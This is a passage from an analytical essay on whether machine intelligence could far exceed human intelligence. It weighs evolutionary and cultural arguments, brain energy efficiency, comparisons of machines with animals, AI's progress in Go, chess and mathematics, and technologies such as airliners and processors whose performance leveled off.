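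However, some evidence suggests that the brain's basic circuits have little room for improvement. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth points out in Scientific American that the brains of bees, octopuses, crows and mammals look nothing alike, yet share the same basic circuits for vision, smell, navigation and remembering sequences of events. When separate lineages arrive at the same solution, it is often hard to improve on. But all these circuits are made of neurons, and none evolved for engineering or mathematics.

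### Accumulated knowledge

Human achievements may owe less to individual brains than the evolutionary argument assumes. Joseph Henrich's 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success* attributes them largely to culture, the knowledge that people copy from one another and build up over generations. *Limits to Learning*, a blog essay that applies Henrich's ideas to AI, gives the example of Arctic explorers who starved because they lacked the Inuit's knowledge of how to build igloos, hunt local animals and make clothes. Europeans also used Roman numerals for over a thousand years, although they are awkward for arithmetic and schoolchildren now easily learn a better system.

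Humans inherit an ability to learn language, algebra and engineering from other people, and this is itself a large difference between what human and chimpanzee brains can do. The essay therefore goes too far when it calls the difference in individual intelligence between chimpanzees and humans "small to none" and attributes the gap in achievement to an inborn human urge to imitate.

The cultural account weakens the case for a nearby ceiling, because if our achievements came mostly from culture, they aren't evidence that selection perfected the individual brain. It also weakens a common argument for very powerful machines, which is that if a modest change in brains was enough to take us from the chimpanzee's way of life to the Moon, another such change might achieve as much again. If most of that progress came from starting to share knowledge, it may have been a one-time gain that a more intelligent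 machine can't repeat.

Yudkowsky replies that people may have only just begun to benefit from sharing skills. Language passes them on slowly and imperfectly, whereas an AI could copy a complete skill to thousands of other AIs. He admits that the first small ability to share might have mattered more than every later improvement, but objects that the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing. This is only weak evidence against the idea that sharing gave a one-time benefit, since much else changed after printing.

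*Limits to Learning* concludes that a lack of data will hold machines back just as it does people. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero surpassed centuries of human Go within days because it could play itself as many times as needed, but most real-world tasks do not allow unlimited practice. The lack of data is probably a serious bottleneck, but it does not put a ceiling near human level. A machine starts with far more of humanity's written knowledge than anyone could read, and its copies can pool what they learn afterward. In mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, machines have already gone beyond what they could have learned by imitation.

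### Neurons and transistors

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the authors of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, use a comparison of speeds to show how far brains are from what physics allows. If Anyone Builds It's *How smart could a superintelligence get?* explains the assumptions behind it. A transistor can switch about 10^9 times a second, while even a fast neuron fires only about 100 times. Suppose that reproducing the effect of one firing takes 1,000 switches in series, each of which has to wait for the one before. The machine can then do the work of 10^9 / 1,000, or 10^6, successive firings per second. Its advantage is

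10^6 / 100 = 10,000.

At that rate a year of human thought would take 53 minutes.

The 1,000 switches are only those that must happen in sequence, and the machine could use any number of other transistors in parallel. Yudkowsky and Soares also leave out the work of deciding whether a neuron should fire, though they would be surprised if that took well over 1,000 sequential steps.

The total amount of computation still matters because it determines how much hardware is needed. In a report for the funder Coefficient Giving, Joseph Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second could match the brain's performance, given the right software. He put the chance that it would take more than 10^21 at under 10%. A mind 10,000 times faster than a person would need about 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second if the lower figure is right, or ten billion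 if the higher one is. Either way, the same hardware could instead run 10,000 minds at human speed.

Today's AI systems are far from 10,000 times human speed. Language models typically write tens or hundreds of words a second, perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person speaks. They aren't faster partly because their chips spend so much time moving data. The comparison is still sound as a claim about what is physically possible.

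A faster mind that used the same methods on the same information would reach the same conclusions sooner, including the wrong ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that sped-up humans would not be superintelligences, and that the dominant species on Earth is not the one with the fastest neurons. Speed helps most when each step depends on the last. Neurons fire so slowly that anything a person does in one second can involve only about 100 sequential steps, no matter how many neurons take part.

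One argument for a ceiling at human level is that time can fully substitute for quality of thought. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, so a person with enough paper and patience could carry out any calculation that a machine can. Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002) includes a fictional theorem along these lines, that a mind that reaches human level can think about anything thinkable. Yudkowsky replies that a person who can't grasp linear algebra could simulate von Neumann on paper and still not understand linear algebra. The ceiling argument would also imply that an immortal mouse had reached the ceiling. Simulating a brain on paper is also impractical, since at one operation per second, a single second of brain activity would take more than 30 million years on Carlsmith's lower figure.

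### The dispute over the brain's efficiency

Brains may be slow because running faster takes more energy. The blogger Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that a brain running a thousand times faster would use about 10 kilowatts instead of 10 watts. At a million times its normal speed, it would use 10 megawatts and become hotter than the surface of the Sun.

Cannell concludes that the brain is about as efficient as any conventional learning machine could be with 10 watts of power, a radius of 10 centimeters and a human lifetime of experience. If so, engineers would use up most of the possible improvement in hardware efficiency just to match the brain, and machines would be less likely to surpass it by a wide margin soon afterward. Yudkowsky had estimated that the brain's efficiency was about six orders of magnitude below the limit.

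Their disagreement is mainly about energy. Cannell starts from Landauer's limit, the minimum heat released by erasing a bit, and adds the energy needed to erase it reliably, to represent numbers by the strength of a signal, as synapses do, and to send signals along wires. By his figures, multiplying two 8-bit numbers this way takes about 6,000 electronvolts. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* argues that a digital multiplication physically requires less than 0.32 electronvolts, and that moving a bit requires no energy. For example, a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

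An ordinary circuit would need more than 0.32 electronvolts, but at Landauer's limit even a circuit that erased 1,000 bits would need only about 20 electronvolts, 1/300 of Cannell's figure. Cannell replied that he had meant conventional computers, which lose the energy of each signal as heat, and agreed that he should say so more carefully.

A prize contest that Cannell helped to fund produced a more direct test. His theory implies that a conventional wire must lose at least about 10 femtojoules (10^−14 joules) for every bit it carries one millimeter. One participant calculated that a commercially available coaxial cable loses about 0.05 femtojoules, about 200 times less. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* also reports Steven Byrnes's objection that Cannell's model of a wire conflicts with standard electronics formulas. The organizer, who had once given a talk on Cannell's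 view, became "much more skeptical" of it. The cable shows that the bound isn't a law of physics. But it is far too thick to fit inside a chip or a brain, so it doesn't show that thin, densely packed wires could lose much less energy than they do now.

Even if Cannell is right about hardware, the limit applies to machines with a brain's size and power supply, and AI developers don't have to stay within 10 watts. Cannell thought the world could support billions of human-level AIs at about a kilowatt each, and he said he did not rule out AI reaching extreme superhuman levels. He was arguing against a scenario in which an AI makes itself vastly more capable almost overnight on the hardware it already has.

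For that scenario, software matters more than energy, and Cannell's evidence about software is weaker. He leaves out the methods people use for research and other complex reasoning, and accepts that brains are probably inefficient at newer tasks such as multiplying large numbers. His clearest example is vision. People recognize complex scenes in a tenth of a second to a second, which allows only a dozen to a hundred steps in sequence, close to the fewest possible. Cannell extends this result to other kinds of thinking because the same type of brain tissue can learn many tasks. But natural selection had hundreds of millions of years to improve vision and almost no time to improve the abilities people use in science and engineering.

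## Machines that outperform living things

Machines are not limited to the designs that biology allows, and they already lift more, travel faster and calculate more accurately than any animal. Some people argue that, because thinking is also a physical process, engineers should be able to build machines that think much better than people.

In *The Problem*, MIRI argues that once people automate a computational task, computers generally end up doing it far better, faster and on a larger scale than humans can. MIRI thinks it would be "incredibly strange" if this pattern held for every skill machines already have but not for science and engineering.

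The strength of this argument depends on what machines do better than living things, and by how much. *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions*, a project by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists 32 problems that both evolution and engineers have worked on, from jumping to liver function. For each one, the group planned to find out how long engineers took to match evolution's best design and then to double its performance. The project has no overall results, but a quick look at the list gives a mixed picture. Solar panels capture about 20% of the energy in sunlight, while most crops capture around 1%. However, a kilogram of fat stores about 20 times as much energy as a kilogram of the best batteries, and no machine can replace a liver for long.

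### Wheels, engines and calculators

A person walking at a comfortable pace uses about 3 joules to move each kilogram of body weight one meter. Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues (2025), in *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined*, put the figure for motor vehicles at about 30 joules per kilogram of passenger, which makes walking ten times as efficient. But their totals imply that cars weigh about 15 times as much as the people in them. If the car's weight is included, driving takes about 2 joules per kilogram, slightly less than walking.

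A bicycle is a better test of the wheel, because a human body still supplies the power. On a flat road, a cyclist uses roughly a fifth of the energy a walker uses to cover the same distance. *The Motion of Body Center of Mass During Walking* explains why walking takes so much energy. At every step, a walker has to swing a leg into position and push the body upward and forward again, whereas a wheel keeps turning.

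The wheel's advantage depends on the ground, however. A wheel pushed from behind can't roll over a step as high as its own radius, and it sinks into soft sand. People have built tens of millions of kilometers of roads to give wheels a suitable surface, and the figures above don't include that work. In parts of the Middle East, where roads were poor, people gave up carts and used camels instead for centuries.

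Bad terrain is one reason no animal has wheels. Another is that a wheel has to spin freely, so nerves and blood vessels can't cross the axle without twisting. Muscles would also have trouble driving a wheel, since they work by pulling two attached parts together. And evolution proceeds by small steps, each of which has to be useful, but a partly formed wheel is useless. Bacteria do have a rotating tail with a tiny motor at its base, which is possible because a single cell has no blood vessels. Wheels fit the argument well because the obstacles come from how animals grow and evolve, and engineers face none of them.

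Machines do less well when engineers copy the animal's design. The usual measure for legged robots is the cost of transport, the energy used divided by the product of weight and distance. *Linking Gait Dynamics to Mechanical Cost of Legged Locomotion* gives about 0.41 for a person walking slowly and 0.11 for Cornell Ranger, which it calls the most economical two-legged robot. But Ranger walks at little more than half the person's speed, and its figure leaves out the energy its control system uses. According to *Insect-Inspired Robots*, six-legged robots weighing two or three kilograms have a cost of transport of about 2, no better than animals their size.

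Robots are also slow runners. *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* (2026) finds that their top speeds are still well below those of animals, even for robots with wheels on their legs. It gives a formula for the top speed of a mammal of mass *m* kilograms, in kilometers per hour:

25.5 × *m*^0.26 × (1 − e^(−22 × *m*^(−0.6))).

The formula predicts a top speed of about 62 km/h for a 50-kilogram animal and 41 km/h for one that weighs as much as a car. Any car can go much faster than that on a road. Engineers long ago built wheeled vehicles that are faster than the fastest animals, but they still haven't built a legged machine that is.

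How far engines outperform muscles depends on whether one measures efficiency or power. Muscle turns about 25% of the energy it uses into work, while Ranger's motors average 65%. No motor can exceed 100%, so machines can never be more than four times as efficient as muscle. Power has no such limit. A laborer can sustain about 75 watts through a working day, while the largest ship engines produce about 80 million watts, as much as a million laborers. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that all the wild land mammals on Earth together use about 2 billion watts to move around, roughly the output of one large power station. Similarly, the strongest people can lift about half a tonne from the floor, while the largest cranes can lift 20,000 tonnes.

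Machines have their biggest lead in arithmetic. A champion of mental calculation needs about half a minute to multiply two eight-digit numbers. One core of an ordinary laptop does at least a billion such multiplications a second, so it is about 30 billion times as fast, and it almost never makes a mistake.

Computers' lead in arithmetic reflects how badly brains suit the task more than how well computers think. Joseph Carlsmith thought 10^15 operations per second would likely be enough to match a brain. If a brain performs about that many, a mental arithmetic champion uses about 3 × 10^16 operations on one multiplication, while an electronic circuit needs a few thousand. The lead in arithmetic is therefore a poor guide to tasks such as vision, where brains use their resources far better.

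A fast chip also doesn't make every program it runs good at arithmetic. In 2020 the language model GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplication problems wrong, although the chips it ran on did trillions of multiplications a second. To think well, a machine needs the right software as well as fast parts, and calculators are evidence only that the parts can be fast.

### The AI Impacts study of flight

Airplanes are the most popular example in this argument. AI Impacts compared two animals with nine machines in *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020), and later added a tenth. The study measured the distance each flyer covers per unit of energy. It also multiplied that distance by the flyer's mass, which shows how far each could go if its energy supply were proportional to its mass. The table gives the average estimates for some of the flyers.

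| Flyer | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 350,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 240 |
| Spirit of Butts' Farm, a model airplane that crossed the Atlantic | 0.12 | 32 |
| Gossamer Albatross, a pedal-powered aircraft | 0.32 | 3.3 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.042 | 0.13 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus Zephyr S, a solar-powered drone (added in 2022) | 112 | 1,490 |

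The albatross figures come from Fernandez (2020), *Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight*. The birds average 12 meters per second over the ground and use about 50 joules per second, so they travel 240 meters per kilojoule. Multiplying by their weight of 5.9 to 12.7 kilograms gives 1.4 to 3.0 kg·m/J.

Before the Zephyr was added to the comparison, animals led on both measures. The albatross was about two to eight times as efficient as the 747 on the measure that counted mass. On the other, the monarch was 3,000 to 20,000 times as efficient as the best machine, the model airplane. Katja Grace, who edited the study, wrote in *flights of wonder* that "Evolution mostly won" and that a monarch can probably fly at least 100 kilometers on the energy in a quarter of a raspberry, not counting the energy it gets from the wind.

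Much of the monarch's lead comes from the choice of measure. A butterfly weighs about half a gram, and moving so little mass takes very little energy, even when done inefficiently. When the measure accounts for mass, the monarch ranks below the 747 and several other aircraft. Neither measure accounts for speed, and the 747 cruises about 20 times as fast as an albatross.

The sample was also small and informal. AI Impacts started with the 747, the albatross and the monarch, noticed that their scores for mass times distance were surprisingly close, and then looked for machines built to save fuel. It added several other planes "for reasons that are now obscure". None of the animals or machines had evolved or been designed purely to do well on either measure, so AI Impacts called the results weak evidence about what evolution or engineers could achieve.

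In October 2022, AI Impacts added the Zephyr S drone to its comparison, which reversed one of its two findings. The drone scored about 50 times as high as the albatross on mass times distance, so engineers now beat evolution on that measure. The monarch still won on distance alone, but its lead shrank to a factor of about 200. Adding a single aircraft changed the result, which shows that the original sample was a poor guide to the best that engineers can do.

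The Zephyr's score has a serious flaw, however, because it counts only one full charge of the drone's batteries. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) divides the length of a record flight, 56,000 kilometers, by the energy in that charge. The batteries weigh 24 kilograms and hold 435 watt-hours per kilogram, or about 37,600 kilojoules in total, which gives 1,490 meters per kilojoule. But solar panels recharge the batteries by day, so the Zephyr must have used far more energy than one charge during the flight. The U.S. Army's *APNT/Space CFT concludes high altitude experimentation* (2022) reports that the flight lasted 64 days. AI Impacts put it at 26 days, which was the previous record.

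AI Impacts left out the solar energy on purpose, just as it left out the wind energy that albatrosses and butterflies use. An albatross still gets a stable score because it keeps using its own energy as it flies, but the Zephyr's score rises the longer it stays in the air. If the drone had flown for twice as long on the same batteries, its score would have doubled, though it would have been no more efficient.

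A little physics shows that 112 can't be a measure of efficient flight. In level flight, the wings have to hold up the aircraft's weight and the engine has to overcome drag. If the lift is *R* times the drag, and a fraction *e* of the energy goes into pushing the aircraft forward, then

mass × distance / energy = *R* × *e* / *g*,

where *g* is the strength of gravity, about 9.8 meters per second squared. A 747's lift is about 17 times its drag, and its engines put roughly 35% of the fuel's energy into pushing it forward, which gives 0.61, the same as in the table. A score of 112 would require *R* × *e* to be about 1,100. The best gliders have an *R* of about 70, and *e* can't be more than 1.

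If the Zephyr emptied and refilled its batteries once a day for 64 days, its score would be about 1.7 instead of 112. That is within the albatross's range, even without counting the solar power that went straight to the motors in daytime. On distance alone, the drone would fly about 23 meters per kilojoule, less than the model airplane.

The same correction also lowers the albatross's score. An albatross has an *R* of about 20, so if its muscles are 25% efficient, it should score about 0.5 in still air. Wind probably accounts for the rest of its score of 2.2. When neither gets energy from its surroundings, a large seabird and a large airliner fly about equally efficiently.

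This also matters for an inference that AI Impacts drew in 2020 and left out of the later version. All the scores for mass times distance were within a factor of 100 of one another. That seemed to be some evidence that performance falls in a natural band, and that more effort would not easily raise it far above that band. The Zephyr's corrected score is inside the band, although its uncorrected score was far above it and seemed to refute the inference. The formula gives a reason for such a band, because *e* cannot exceed 1 and nobody has found a way to raise *R* into the hundreds.

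As with muscles and engines, evolution has often equaled the best machines, or come within a small factor of them, when the measure is a ratio with a physical limit. Machines lead by factors of thousands or millions where they can be bigger or use more energy. The same may be true of brains. MIRI grants that today's computers are far less energy-efficient than brains, but a machine that never matched the brain's efficiency could still do far more thinking by using far more power. Total performance matters more than efficiency for the risk argument, because an inefficient machine can still be dangerous.

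A better objection from skeptics is that engineers have built only specialized flying machines. An eagle can spot a goat, drag it off a cliff, eat it, land on a ledge and raise young, while an airliner needs runways, fuel deliveries and mechanics. Part of the reason is that there is little demand for an aircraft that does everything an eagle does. Still, the machines that beat animals by the widest margins mostly do one job under conditions people have arranged for them. Superintelligence would have to outperform people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and wheels and wings provide little evidence about whether such breadth is possible.

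### AlphaGo Zero's three days

Games and other mental tasks are more relevant to whether intelligence has a ceiling. MIRI's main example is DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which went from no knowledge of Go to playing better than any human in three days, without training on any human games.

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search program. The network estimates which moves in a position are promising and who will win. The search uses those estimates to look ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network would alone. AlphaGo Zero plays both sides of a game this way. Training then adjusts the network to better predict the moves the search chose and the player who won. A better network improves the search, which produces better games for training, and the cycle repeats.

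*Learning to Play* (2026) recounts that after 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the original AlphaGo. During training it discovered standard corner openings that every serious human player studies, and it later preferred some outside traditional Go knowledge. This is good evidence that the best human players were well below the ceiling in Go, even though people had studied the game for well over two thousand years.

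In those three days, AlphaGo Zero played about 4.9 million games against itself, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years. Training time depends mostly on how many chips a developer can afford, so the three-day figure is less informative than it sounds. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that AlphaZero, a later version that also learned chess, used thousands of specialized chips for several days. Wu's program, KataGo, became stronger than a leading rival after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics chips. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, Liu and Wang (2026) took five months to train a program from scratch to about AlphaGo's level because they had only seven chips.

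Researchers had been working on Go programs for almost fifty years before AlphaGo Zero began its three days of training. According to *The Problem*, AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one to the best. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) describes a similar leap in six months, but contrasts it with Grace's longer view, in which Go programs had improved fairly gradually until then.

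### How long AI takes to pass through the human range

Near the end of *The Problem*, MIRI makes the much broader claim that AI vastly outstrips any human at X as soon as it "can do X at all (or very soon afterwards)". It considers this pattern so common that it is barely worth mentioning.

When the essay appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, one reader objected that the claim was false for chess, Go, mathematics, essay writing, coding and recognizing dogs in photographs. In each case, machines had taken years or decades to go from passable to clearly superhuman, or had not yet become superhuman. The claim is roughly true of Go only if "doing Go at all" means beating one of the thousand best professionals.

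AI Impacts (2020) estimates that these crossings took three years for ImageNet, a test of labeling photographs, but decades for games.

| Task | Start and end of the crossing | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman, 1957–2006 | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman, before 1987 to 2017 | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
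| ImageNet | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

The start and end dates involve some judgment. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, had little evidence about early programs, and chose 1987 as the start date because they were above beginner level by then, according to informed guesses. In chess, many people would choose 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, as the end date. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses 2006, when a program's rating first passed the highest that any human had reached.

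In chess, whether programs passed the best humans "soon" depends on the starting point. Programs rose from about 800 points in 1957 to 2,902 in 2006, or about 43 points a year. At that average rate, the climb from professional level, about 2,200 points, would have taken about 16 years. Over the next 14 years, the best rating rose to 3,558, or about 47 points a year. The early ratings are unreliable, so these rates are rough. But programs didn't slow down as they passed the best humans, as they would have if human champions had been close to the ceiling. They slowed later, as they neared what may be perfect play.

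Machines may take so long to get from the level of the worst human players to that of the best because the human range is wide. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* finds that this range looks large compared with the space below it, at least on tasks people care about, even though human brains are all very similar. A program that improved steadily would then take a long time to cross it. We can't infer from this how much space there is above the best players.

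A LessWrong user who defended MIRI's essay agreed that the passage was hyperbolic. The user suggested saying instead that once AI can compete with human professionals at a task, people usually stop being able to compete "within just a handful of years". The user thought the essay's real point would still hold, because many people wrongly think that skilled humans are near the top of what is possible in most fields.

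The defender also tried to save something closer to the original claim by defining tasks more narrowly. Suppose someone needs a program that mislabels fewer than 10% of photographs, where a skilled person mislabels about 5%. The best network of 2012 mislabeled about 16%, so it couldn't do the job. By 2014 the best network mislabeled about 7%, which was accurate enough, and it immediately did the job far faster and more cheaply than any person.

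That is true, but it makes the claim much weaker. If a machine counts as doing a task only once it is nearly as good as a person, it will obviously pass human level soon afterward. And in this example, the machine's huge lead is in speed and cost. No machine can beat a skilled person's accuracy by more than the remaining 5 percentage points.

The first reader agreed that people underestimate how much better than humans machines could become, but still cared about the timing. If AI systems stay near human level for several years before they become vastly superhuman, researchers can study them, learn to control them and use them for safety research. The defender doubted that a window of about three years would change the conclusion, but another of the essay's critics thought it would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

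The time machines take to cross the human range also depends on whether one times a single program or the whole field. A participant in *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* counts from the first system that reached the lowest human level, so AlphaZero's hours of self-play don't count as a fast crossing. The participant allows that those hours may be more relevant to how fast a transformative AI would pass the human frontier. Researchers may need decades to find a method that works, but once they have one, a program may cross the range within days, leaving little warning, if the task allows unlimited practice.

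Machines have since improved faster at mathematics, which was on the first reader's list, than they did at games. GPT-3 struggled with two-digit multiplication in 2020, and about six years later an Anthropic researcher working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. That progress wasn't immediate, but it took a small fraction of the half century that chess programs needed to get from beginner level to beating everyone.

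## Machines that stopped improving, and what analogies can show

Some machines improved quickly for decades and then stopped. People who doubt that AI will far surpass humans cite these cases, much as people who expect it to do so cite cars and cranes.

### Airliners

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski used the history of airliners as a parable in Idle Words' *Web Design* (2014), a talk to designers. He imagined a Boeing engineer in 1965 who had seen airliners get faster in every decade of his life.

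| Period | Airliner | Speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 1920s | Junkers G-24 | 170 |
| 1930s | DC-3 | 333 |
| 1940s | Stratocruiser | 480 |
| 1950s | Boeing 707 | Nearly 1,000 |
| 2014 | Boeing 787 | About 900 |

While Boeing was developing the 747, its top engineers were working on an airliner that would fly at about 2,900 km/h. The company saw the 747 as a stopgap that would switch to carrying freight once the faster plane arrived. But Boeing's supersonic plane never entered service, and airliners got slightly slower. MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn't commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* gives cruising speeds of 480 to 510 knots in 2009, compared with 525 knots for the 707.

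The main reason is fuel. Slate explains that drag grows roughly with the square of speed, so flying 10% faster takes about 21% more fuel. By the same rule, doubling the speed takes about four times as much fuel, and doubling it again takes about 16 times the original amount. The first doubling cuts a six-hour flight by three hours, but the second saves only another hour and a half.

Time on the ground further reduces the benefit of a faster plane. In a blog post, the computer scientist Daniel Lemire (2015) described a seven-hour flight to Europe, plus two hours getting to the airport and waiting. A plane twice as fast would shorten that nine-hour trip by only 39%.

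Engineers did know how to build faster airliners. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. But supersonic planes make a loud boom, and many countries banned them from flying over land, which MIT's Mark Drela calls "pretty much a show-stopper". Boom Supersonic's *Why hasn't airline travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* puts more of the blame on these bans, and on governments that built large supersonic planes before the technology could make them efficient. Boom has an interest in this explanation because it wants to sell supersonic airliners, but if the explanation is right, airliners could get faster again.

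The machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel (2026) applied Cegłowski's parable to AI in *When will language models be good enough?* and wondered whether language models would also reach a point where further improvement was possible but not worth the cost.

### Clock speeds, engines and codes

Processor clock speeds leveled off more abruptly. A processor works in steps, and its clock speed is the number of steps it takes per second. In 2004 Intel introduced a Pentium 4 that ran at 3.8 gigahertz, or 3.8 billion steps a second. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling* cites predictions from 2002 that processors would reach 30 gigahertz by 2010. In 2024 the fastest desktop processors reached only about 6 gigahertz.

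The obstacle was heat, as National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) explains. Switching a transistor takes energy proportional to *CV*², where *V* is the voltage and *C* is the capacitance, the amount of charge needed to raise the voltage by one unit. For years, engineers shrank both the transistors and the voltage by a factor of about 1.4 in each generation. *C* then fell by 1.4 and *V*² by 1.4², so each switch took 1.4³ times less energy. At the same time, 1.4² times as many transistors fit in the same area, and each could switch 1.4 times as often. Heat per unit of area therefore changed by a factor of

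1.4² × 1.4 / 1.4³ = 1.

Eventually engineers could not lower the voltage much further, because transistors that work at very low voltages leak current even when they are off. With the voltage fixed, each new generation reduces the energy per switch by a factor of only 1.4, and the heat per unit of area roughly doubles. Air cooling can remove only about 130 watts from a processor, so designers stopped raising the clock speed and put several processors on each chip instead.

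Computers kept improving in other ways after clock speeds stopped rising, so the plateau did not mean that computing had reached its limit. The Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025) plots 9,161 test results from 2017 to 2024 and finds that processors continued to get faster without higher clock speeds. Progress was much quicker in the chips that developers use for AI. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the speed of these chips at 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, or about 127-fold in a decade. That is at least as fast as single processors improved before 2004, when they gained about a hundredfold in ten years, according to National Research Council figures.

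The new route has limits too. The rate at which these chips can fetch data from memory doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, which is about an eightfold increase in a decade. Using many processors at once also helps only with tasks that can be divided among them.

Heat engines, such as the turbines in power stations, face a limit of a different kind. Building on work by the French engineer Sadi Carnot in 1824, physicists showed that an engine can turn at most a fraction

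1 − *T*(cold) / *T*(hot)

of its heat into work, where the temperatures are those of its surroundings and its heat source, measured from absolute zero. The steam engines of the early 1700s managed roughly half a percent. The best gas-fired power stations now manage about 64%. Their gas burns at around 1,600°C, or 1,870 degrees above absolute zero, and their surroundings are at about 290, so the Carnot limit is about 85%. Engineers have already improved efficiency more than a hundredfold, and at that temperature they can improve it by at most another third. Materials that withstand hotter gas would raise the limit, but never above 100%.

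Error-correcting codes are even closer to their limit. These codes add extra bits to a message so that the receiver can correct errors caused by noise. If a noisy line flips 11% of the bits at random, sending every bit three times and taking a majority vote still leaves more than 3% of the bits wrong. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that far better codes exist and that there is a limit to how good they can be. On this line, a thousand transmitted bits can reliably carry a message of at most 500 bits, whatever code is used.

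Shannon's proof gave no practical way to build such a code. The codes that engineers used for radio signals in the 1980s typically needed about twice the minimum power. Turbo codes, introduced in 1993, reduced the excess to less than 20%. In 2001 researchers simulated a code that needed less than 1% extra, so no future intelligence can save more than that remaining 1%.

In all four cases, something related to the stalled quantity kept improving.

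| What leveled off | Main cause | What kept improving |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of heat engines | Law of nature | Total power |
| Efficiency of error-correcting codes | Law of nature | Total amount of data sent |
| Clock speed | Rising cost of removing heat | Computing with many processors at once |
| Speed of airliners | Rising cost and little demand | Fuel economy |

### Which causes could apply to intelligence

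A law of nature is the only one of these causes that creates a true ceiling. Engineers can calculate the ceiling for engines and codes, and how far below it existing designs are. Nobody can do this for intelligence. Landauer's limit gives the minimum heat released by erasing a bit, but it doesn't give a maximum quality of thought. AIXI has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, but nobody knows how people would score.

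Intelligence may have a counterpart to the Carnot limit, but there is no accepted theory of how far above human intelligence it would be. AI researchers are in a similar position to engine builders in 1750, who could see that their machines wasted heat but could not tell whether the best possible engine would be two or a hundred times as efficient.

Rising cost is a more plausible reason for AI to level off. Raffel cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training a leading model grows about fivefold each year, and leaked documents suggesting that OpenAI spends roughly $10 billion on training. If a $10 billion cost grew at that rate, it would exceed $1 trillion within three years. Investors would need extraordinary returns to justify paying that, and they could not sustain such growth for long.

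But Epoch also estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a 23-fold reduction in three years. A level that is too expensive to reach today may therefore be affordable a few years later. High costs can slow or pause progress, but they don't show how capable machines will eventually become.

Raffel also argues that people may not need much more capable models. He doubts that a model has to solve open problems in mathematics to provide a taco recipe. He also describes how Anthropic's model Fable built an elaborate system for taking screenshots of an app, then fixed a small display fault by changing two lines. Raffel thinks a weaker model with suitable tools would have done this better, and that developers might do well to focus on shrinking models that are already good enough.

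He is probably right about recipes and small repairs. But the needs of most users don't determine how capable the best machines become. Few passengers would pay to cross an ocean in half the time, but the United States still built the SR-71, a spy plane that flew at three times the speed of sound. Someone looking for a new drug or a flaw in an enemy's software may pay a great deal for a slightly better model. And a single very capable system could cause a catastrophe, even if everyone else was content with a cheaper one.

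Demand can also return. In 2014, Cegłowski thought the industry was turning away from very high performance because computers were becoming good enough for most people. AI then created enormous demand for fast chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that by early 2026 investors valued the chip designer NVIDIA at $4.5 trillion.

### What makes an analogy strong

Cegłowski has also presented the opposite analogy. In *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), a talk that later argues against fears of AI, he notes that someone who saw a cheetah before the industrial age might have thought nothing could go faster. A motorcycle can go faster, although evolution could never have produced one directly. He accepts that intelligence probably has some limit, but sees no reason to assume people are near it. He says the smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as a person, or sixty thousand times as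 smart.

If one person can draw such different lessons from machines, we need a way to tell good analogies from bad ones. Counting similarities is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of the philosopher Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that other planets might have life because, like the Earth, they orbit the Sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. The argument is weak because Reid had little reason to think these features make life possible, and he knew almost nothing about the conditions that do.

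The philosopher Mary Hesse therefore required a causal connection. The features that two things share must help produce the result in the first case, and the second case must not lack anything essential to that result. This is a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity, such as its color, its crooked path and its ability to melt metal. He correctly predicted that metal points would attract lightning too, although he knew of no causal link between those twelve properties and the attraction.

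Paul Bartha, another philosopher, proposed a looser version with two conditions. In the familiar case, the shared features must be clearly connected to the result, whether causally, statistically or mathematically. There must also be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference between the two cases. The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general rule can separate good analogies from bad ones, and thinks each analogy depends on particular facts about the things it compares. In practice, applying Bartha's conditions also requires looking up those facts.

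The first analogy is MIRI's argument that machines will outthink people because they already outlift and outrun animals. A crane can lift more than a person because it is bigger, is made of steel and uses far more power. Data centers have similar advantages over brains, so the argument passes the first half of the test.

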